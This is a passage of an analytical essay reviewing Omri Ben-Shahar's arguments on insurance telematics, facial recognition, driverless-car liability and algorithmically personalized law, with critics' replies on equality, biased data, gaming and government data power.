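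New York allows tracking but restricts what insurers do with the results. Ben-Shahar quotes state guidelines that bar insurers from using tracking data to raise a premium or refuse a renewal. Data on phone use can't enter the main score but can earn the driver a separate discount, which the insurer must recalculate at each renewal. He finds it hard to see how sparing reckless drivers a higher premium protects consumers, since other customers make up the difference.

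His draft book, which cites law from as late as 2024, treats both states' rules as current. He reports that the California legislature can't rewrite the ban because it rests on a voter initiative, so any change is up to the commissioner. Lara's successor takes office in January 2027.

Ben-Shahar's criticism of California is the more persuasive. If tracking saves even a tenth of the lives he claims, forbidding people to volunteer for it is hard to defend. He is less convincing when he blames privacy law. Proposition 103 reformed insurance pricing, and a speaker on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Tech Roundup Episode 14*, who wants the rules changed, points out that discounts for driving behaviour did not exist when Californians voted. New York's ban on surcharges may not weaken the safety benefit much. The insurer in Soleymanian and colleagues' study never raised anyone's premium because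 of tracking, and its customers still braked less.

### Data precautionism

Ben-Shahar blames these rules on the kind of precaution he attacks in his draft chapters. He calls it "data precautionism" when it is aimed at data technologies, and complains that it persists even after experience has shown that their benefits outweigh the likely harms.

Ben-Shahar's other main example is facial recognition, which police use to find victims of human trafficking. He cites a 2018 letter from 21 state attorneys general, who wrote that Spotlight, a tool from the nonprofit Thorn, had identified more than 18,000 victims and 6,000 traffickers. Thorn says that police using its software found more than 9,000 children. The two sets of figures overlap, because both cover Thorn's software. Ben-Shahar admits that nobody has audited Thorn's figures and that he has only a "collage of reports". Neither set measures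 how many victims the police would have found without the software.

Ben-Shahar also presents the European Union's AI Act as an example of precaution that ignores such benefits. The act forbids companies to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. But it lets member states allow police to use live facial recognition in public places to search for specific victims of trafficking, which is the use he defends.

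Ben-Shahar could take the costs of error more seriously. He describes Nijeer Parks, a Black man in New Jersey who spent ten days in jail after a false facial recognition match, but argues that privacy rules make such errors more likely by limiting the photographs available for training. More photographs may make the software more accurate, but they would not stop police from arresting someone based on a match alone.

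### The case for drivers' privacy

Ben-Shahar has a good reply to the usual privacy objection. Most websites track people unless they opt out, but drivers have to opt in to usage-based insurance, so their consent means more. He also shows that the Consumer Federation of America had little basis for blaming slow enrolment on privacy fears, since its source quoted a single driver in San Diego. Jin and Vasserman have better evidence of how much drivers mind being tracked. They estimate from customers' choices that the average driver would need $93 to make up for it, though this includes the nuisance and the effort of driving carefully as well as the loss of privacy.

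Events since 2023 have weakened the argument from consent. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that carmakers were sharing people's driving data with insurers. Even *Driver Data* (2024), a RealClearPolicy column defending the market's handling of the issue, accepts that some drivers' premiums rose "by a lot" and that their anger was understandable. The Federal Trade Commission later accused General Motors of selling location and driving data without customers' informed consent. An order finalized in January 2026 bars GM from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Secret tracking also has no safety benefit, because drivers can't respond to a score they don't know about.

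Prince (2026), in *Tel-AI-Matic Privacy*, warns that the data can reveal more than bad driving, including information about health and other protected traits. Regular trips to a cancer clinic, for instance, would show up in a location history. Ben-Shahar's own theory of data pollution is another reason for caution, because a tracker in every car could create a vast database of the nation's movements. He doesn't say how he would tax or limit such a database.

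Much of this conflict is avoidable. A device can measure hard braking without recording where the car is, so California could keep its ban on location data while letting insurers score braking. The scores would be somewhat less accurate, since insurers also use location to judge risk, but drivers would still get the feedback and discounts that seem to make them drive better.

### When the car has no driver

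Ben-Shahar has written little about self-driving cars. He discussed carmakers' liability for their crashes in a 2016 Forbes column, but none of his major works proposes a liability rule for them. His work on tracking describes Tesla as an insurer with unusually good data.

Logue, Ben-Shahar's co-author on insurance, has gone much further on his own. In a 2019 essay he argues that carmakers should be strictly liable for the economic losses from every crash of their vehicles, whether ordinary or automated. This rule would replace lawsuits against drivers, and it would give carmakers a reason to make human drivers safer too, for example by limiting a car's speed. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a narrower scheme the same year. Once highly automated vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road, manufacturers would compensate people injured by them without proof of a defect, much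 as employers pay for injuries at work. Ordinary negligence law would still govern human drivers.

Neither proposal is Ben-Shahar's, but his theory of insurers has an implication for both. Even when a car has no driver whose habits could improve, premiums can put pressure on whoever controls the software or maintains the fleet. An insurer could raise the premium for an operator whose cars brake late or whose latest update causes more collisions.

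Insurers can put less pressure on an operator that doesn't need them. California requires companies that run driverless cars on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, but they may do so with a bond or their own funds instead of an insurance policy. A company that insures itself has no outside insurer checking its work, but it also has less moral hazard because it pays for its own crashes.

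## Personalized law as a thought experiment

An insurer that tracks its customers charges each driver a personal price. In *Personalized Law*, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) would go much further and give each driver personal rules. A rested driver with sharp eyesight might have a limit of 70 miles per hour on a road where a tired driver's limit is 55. They think algorithms could tailor many other laws in the same way, and wrote the book to start a debate about whether governments should try it.

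Legislators would still choose each law's goal, such as preventing road deaths without slowing traffic too much. Programmers would train an algorithm on past records to find which personal traits predict accidents. The algorithm would use each driver's data to set a speed limit, which would appear on the dashboard. Officials would look for undesirable patterns in the results and correct them. On the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast, Ben-Shahar describes an imagined household in which the limit depends partly on how well the driver slept, as measured by a Fitbit.

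### The "reasonable you"

Judges already adapt the law to circumstances. Ben-Shahar (2022), in *What Is Personalized Law?*, gives the example of a dark, rainy night, when the law expects drivers to take more care. But a judge usually asks how an ordinary person should have driven that night, whatever the driver's own abilities. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to make allowances for a man of limited intelligence who had caused a fire. It reasoned that a standard based on each person's own judgment would vary like "the length of the foot of each individual."

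Courts do make some exceptions, expecting more of doctors than of laypeople, and less of children. Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, point out that this only replaces a large group with a smaller one, since a court still compares a surgeon with the average surgeon. They propose replacing the "reasonable person" with the "reasonable you". Suppose a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles per hour hits a child who has run into the street after a ball. A court today would ask whether 35 was a safe speed for a driver with average reactions. Under their proposal, it would ask whether 35 was safe for this driver, given his eyesight, reflexes and record.

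The book applies the idea well beyond accidents. A state could let one 19-year-old buy alcohol and make another wait until 23, based on predictions of who will drink and drive. Poorer or less educated consumers could get more time to cancel a contract. Fines could rise with income, because a $100 ticket hurts a low-wage worker far more than a banker. If someone died without a will, the law could divide the estate the way similar people usually choose to divide theirs.

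Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, a Georgetown essay on the book, warns against treating such cases alike. Fitting a private legal power to its holder's interests is very different from imposing a stricter speed limit on someone because of her history. The inheritance rule is among the mildest proposals, since anyone who dislikes the prediction can write a will.

### A worked example

Suppose a safety device would prevent $40 of expected harm. A skilled person can use it at a cost of $20, but an unskilled person would have to spend $60 to get the same protection. The net gain to society depends on who must use it:

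| Who must use the device | Gain from the skilled person | Gain from the unskilled person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $20 | −$20 | $0 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only the skilled person | $20 | $0 | $20 |

If a court could tell the two people apart, it would require only the skilled one to have the device. But if it had to treat them alike and both obeyed, it would achieve nothing whether it required the device or not.

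Ben-Shahar and Porat acknowledge that people may not obey the law. If it requires both people to use the device, the unskilled person may prefer to skip it and compensate the victims, because compensation costs $40 on average and using the device costs $60. The skilled person still uses it, so the uniform rule produces the same $20 gain as the personalized one. In that case, personalization helps only where the uniform standard is too low and lets skilled people do less than they should.

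A bigger problem arises if people can acquire the skill. Suppose an unskilled person could learn to use the device for $15. Society would gain $5, because the device would then prevent $40 of harm for a total cost of $35. But the learner would have to pay that $35, while someone who stayed unskilled would pay nothing. A uniform rule requiring everyone to use the device would avoid this problem. The unskilled person would expect to pay either $40 in compensation or $35 to learn and comply, so learning would save them $5, the same amount society gains.

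Ben-Shahar and Porat call this a "powerful objection". They reply that courts could judge people by the skill they ought to have acquired. In the example, the training is worth its cost, so a court would treat the unskilled person as skilled, and refusing to learn would no longer let that person avoid the standard for skilled people. The reply works in principle, but a court would need to know what the training would have cost each defendant, which they concede is a lot to ask.

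The incentives are better when the law personalizes by risk instead of skill. In one example, risky people must spend $26 on care and safe people only $6, so a risky person who becomes safe saves $20. Under a uniform standard, that person would save nothing. The reward may be too large, because society gains only $12 from the change.

Examples like these can show that the idea is coherent and that gains are possible, but not how accurately an algorithm would measure skill or risk, what the data would cost, or whether the public would accept the results. In the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), Ben-Shahar also mentions his figure of 12,000 lives a year as a possible benefit of data-driven rules. The studies of tracked drivers don't support that use of the figure, because insurers rewarded careful driving and didn't change anyone's speed limit.

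### Equality and biased data

Ben-Shahar responds to the objection that different rules for different people violate equality before the law. He argues that uniform rules already have unequal effects, and quotes Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. He adds that personalized law would not treat all members of a group the same way, because race, sex or age would be at most one factor among many. But he thinks personalized law suits constitutional rights poorly, because their value to society is much greater than their value to the person who holds them.

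In *Reasonable You*, the Oxford law professor Steel offers what may be a better defence. Steel argues that if fairness depends on how much each person must sacrifice to protect others, a uniform standard treats people unequally, because some find it much harder to meet. Figures in Ben-Shahar and Porat's 2016 article support this. In one example, a uniform standard costs skilled people $8 and unskilled people $24, while personalized standards cost them $13 and $9.

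But personalizing by risk makes the burden less even. A uniform standard costs safe and risky people $16 each, while personalized standards cost them $6 and $26 respectively. Ben-Shahar and Porat agree that distributive justice would not support the heavier burden if the risky people were born with slow reactions. Personalizing by skill spreads the burden more evenly but discourages learning, whereas personalizing by risk rewards improvement but can penalize people for traits they can't change.

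Stremitzer (2024) argues in *The Political Economy of Personalized Law*, a comment in the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*, that uniform rules also have a political advantage because they can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. Influential people will complain if a city sets an absurdly low speed limit for everyone, but if an algorithm gives absurd limits to a few thousand scattered drivers, each may think they are the only one affected. Ben-Shahar replies that today's equal rules leave police and judges plenty of room to discriminate. He also expects that under personalized law most people would face stricter rules in some areas and gentler ones in others, but he admits that a widespread sense of unfair treatment "could crash the system."

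Biased data could make personalized law unfair. If police have stopped Black drivers more often, their records will make Black drivers look more dangerous, even to an algorithm without data on race. Ben-Shahar answers that human judges are biased too and harder to correct. He suggests letting an algorithm propose a decision, such as the amount of bail, which a judge could override by giving reasons. He also says the law must not label people dangerous merely because past policies discriminated against them.

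Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, still considers unequal racial effects likely and says that the book does not discuss them at length. Ben-Shahar and Porat devote a section of about four pages to the legal problem of such effects. Their general answer, that software can measure and correct disparities, is plausible, but a person, not the algorithm, would have to decide which differences in the data come from past injustice and which reflect real danger.

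Even unbiased predictions may be too unstable to serve as law. *Unstable Personalized Law* reports a test of credit-risk predictions in which small changes to the training data changed borrowers' scores but not the model's overall accuracy. If the law used such scores, a borrower could lose a protection just because of whose records the programmers happened to include.

### Gaming

In *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021) imagine a transplant queue that always puts the sickest patient first. Bob, who has a bad liver, drinks a bottle of champagne to make it worse and moves up. Everyone he overtakes is worse off, and his own treatment may cost more. A cruder first-come, first-served rule would give him no reason to do this.

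Companies that personalize prices have the same problem. Someone who wants cheaper Uber rides can check the price of a regular trip and then not book, so that they seem unwilling to pay much. Barry and colleagues conclude that personalized law will work as designed only if nobody can gain by changing their behavior in response, which is very hard to arrange. Publishing the algorithm makes gaming easier, but citizens can't hold the government to account for a secret one. Barry and colleagues still expect personalized law to be useful, but not the utopia some writers predict.

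In *Manipulation*, a chapter of the book, Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) add that people could take advantage of someone else's legal treatment. For instance, a teenager with a low drinking age could buy beer for friends. Ben-Shahar and Porat consider manipulation a minor problem overall because each trait usually has only a small effect on a rule. Where it is a serious threat, they would base rules on traits that people can't manipulate.

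If each trait had only a small effect on a driver's speed limit, drivers would have little reason to change one habit just to earn a higher limit. This doesn't help when a single trait decides the whole obligation, as skill does in the worked example. Using traits that people can't change, such as age, would prevent faking, but it would also give people no reason to improve and bring the law closer to the group classifications that Ben-Shahar wants to avoid.

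### Sharing a road under different rules

Uniform rules help strangers predict one another. A pedestrian who knows the speed limit, for example, has some idea how fast the next car will be going. Ben-Shahar and Porat respond that the risk matters more to the pedestrian than the speed. In their example, under a uniform standard, victims face a 5 percent chance of harm from safe people and a 15 percent chance from risky people. Personalized standards change these figures to 11 and 3 percent, so the average risk falls and the gap narrows.

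The answer fails when people differ in skill. Under a uniform standard, everyone poses a 10 percent risk, while under personalized standards the skilled pose a 2 percent risk and the unskilled 22 percent. With equal numbers of each, the average rises to 12 percent, and a pedestrian can't tell which kind of driver is coming. Ben-Shahar and Porat say that the law could keep a uniform standard wherever the harm to victims outweighs the benefits. That is sensible, but it may rule out personal speed limits on busy roads, where drivers also have to judge each other's speed to merge and overtake.

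Mayson worries that people would lose the shared experience of obeying the same rules, a less practical concern that better predictions would not resolve.

### State power over data

Personalized law would require governments to hold a great deal of personal data, some of it from private companies. Ben-Shahar says on the podcast that this problem would be hard to resolve and would worsen data pollution. In Verfassungsblog (2023), he calls China's social credit system "a startling warning". He defends personalized law by arguing that the fault lies in the Chinese government's goals, and that a liberal democracy could use similar methods for better ones. This is his weakest answer, because a later government with worse goals would inherit the data and the software.

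In *Why Personalized Law?*, Eidenmueller, who teaches law at Oxford, thinks that a radical version of personalized law would end in "a totalitarian dystopia". Eidenmueller also complains that the promise of precision in Ben-Shahar and Porat's book hides the book's real goal of maximizing social welfare. Ben-Shahar and Porat maintain that personalized law could serve any goal, and that legislators would have to be more open about their choices. To program a speed limit, for example, they would have to say how much delay they would accept to prevent one death.

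Klass doubts that legislators can do this in advance. People often discover what they want from a law while working out how to achieve it, and they revise or abandon goals along the way. In *The Law and Big Data* (2017), Devins, Felin and colleagues make a related point about judges, who gradually adapt the law as new kinds of cases arise. An algorithm trained on past cases can't identify a consideration that nobody has needed before. Klass also fears that misconduct by lawmakers would be harder to detect if people received individual commands without an explanation of why theirs differed.

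Government use of personal data could also reduce its supply. A driver who expects her car's records to lower her speed limit has a reason to buy a car that doesn't keep any. Carmakers might then collect less, even though they use the same records to improve their cars. The drivers who kept sharing data would mostly be those who expected favourable treatment, so the algorithm would learn from an unrepresentative group. Ben-Shahar and Porat would let people opt out of some uses of sensitive data, which protects privacy but would make this problem worse.

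### Partial cases

Finland already sets traffic fines according to the offender's daily disposable income. If the fine is half a day's income, someone who earns $100 a day pays $50 and someone who earns $2,000 pays $1,000. Ben-Shahar mentions a story, which he calls anecdotal, of a driver fined the equivalent of about $60,000 for a minor parking offence. He sees nothing wrong with such a fine, because it equalizes the burden.

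The Finnish system is only weak evidence for personalized law. As an essay on the Oxford Law Blogs argues, an income-based fine is still one general rule, much like an income tax. Everyone can read the formula, and the state needs only one verifiable fact about each person and doesn't have to predict anything. Some American courts do consult algorithms that make predictions about individuals, but judges use them for sentencing after a crime, not to tell people in advance how to behave.

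A March 2026 post on the Oxford Law Blogs still described personalized law as a "legal-political demand". Some recent work on AI and negligence has taken a different direction. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asks whether AI can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. If it can, it could help courts apply the common standard that Ben-Shahar and Porat want to replace.

Porat says any real use of personalized law should come gradually, in areas where data about people's differences are especially reliable. Driving may be one of them, since insurers already score it. In *Safety Score Liability*, Ben-Shahar proposes that courts use such scores to decide how much each party to an accident should pay. Liability would depend on how safely people usually behave rather than how careful they were just before the crash. This would reward good habits, and courts would no longer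 have to reconstruct a driver's last few seconds. But two drivers who made the same mistake could owe different amounts, and a victim might receive less because the driver who hit her was usually careful.
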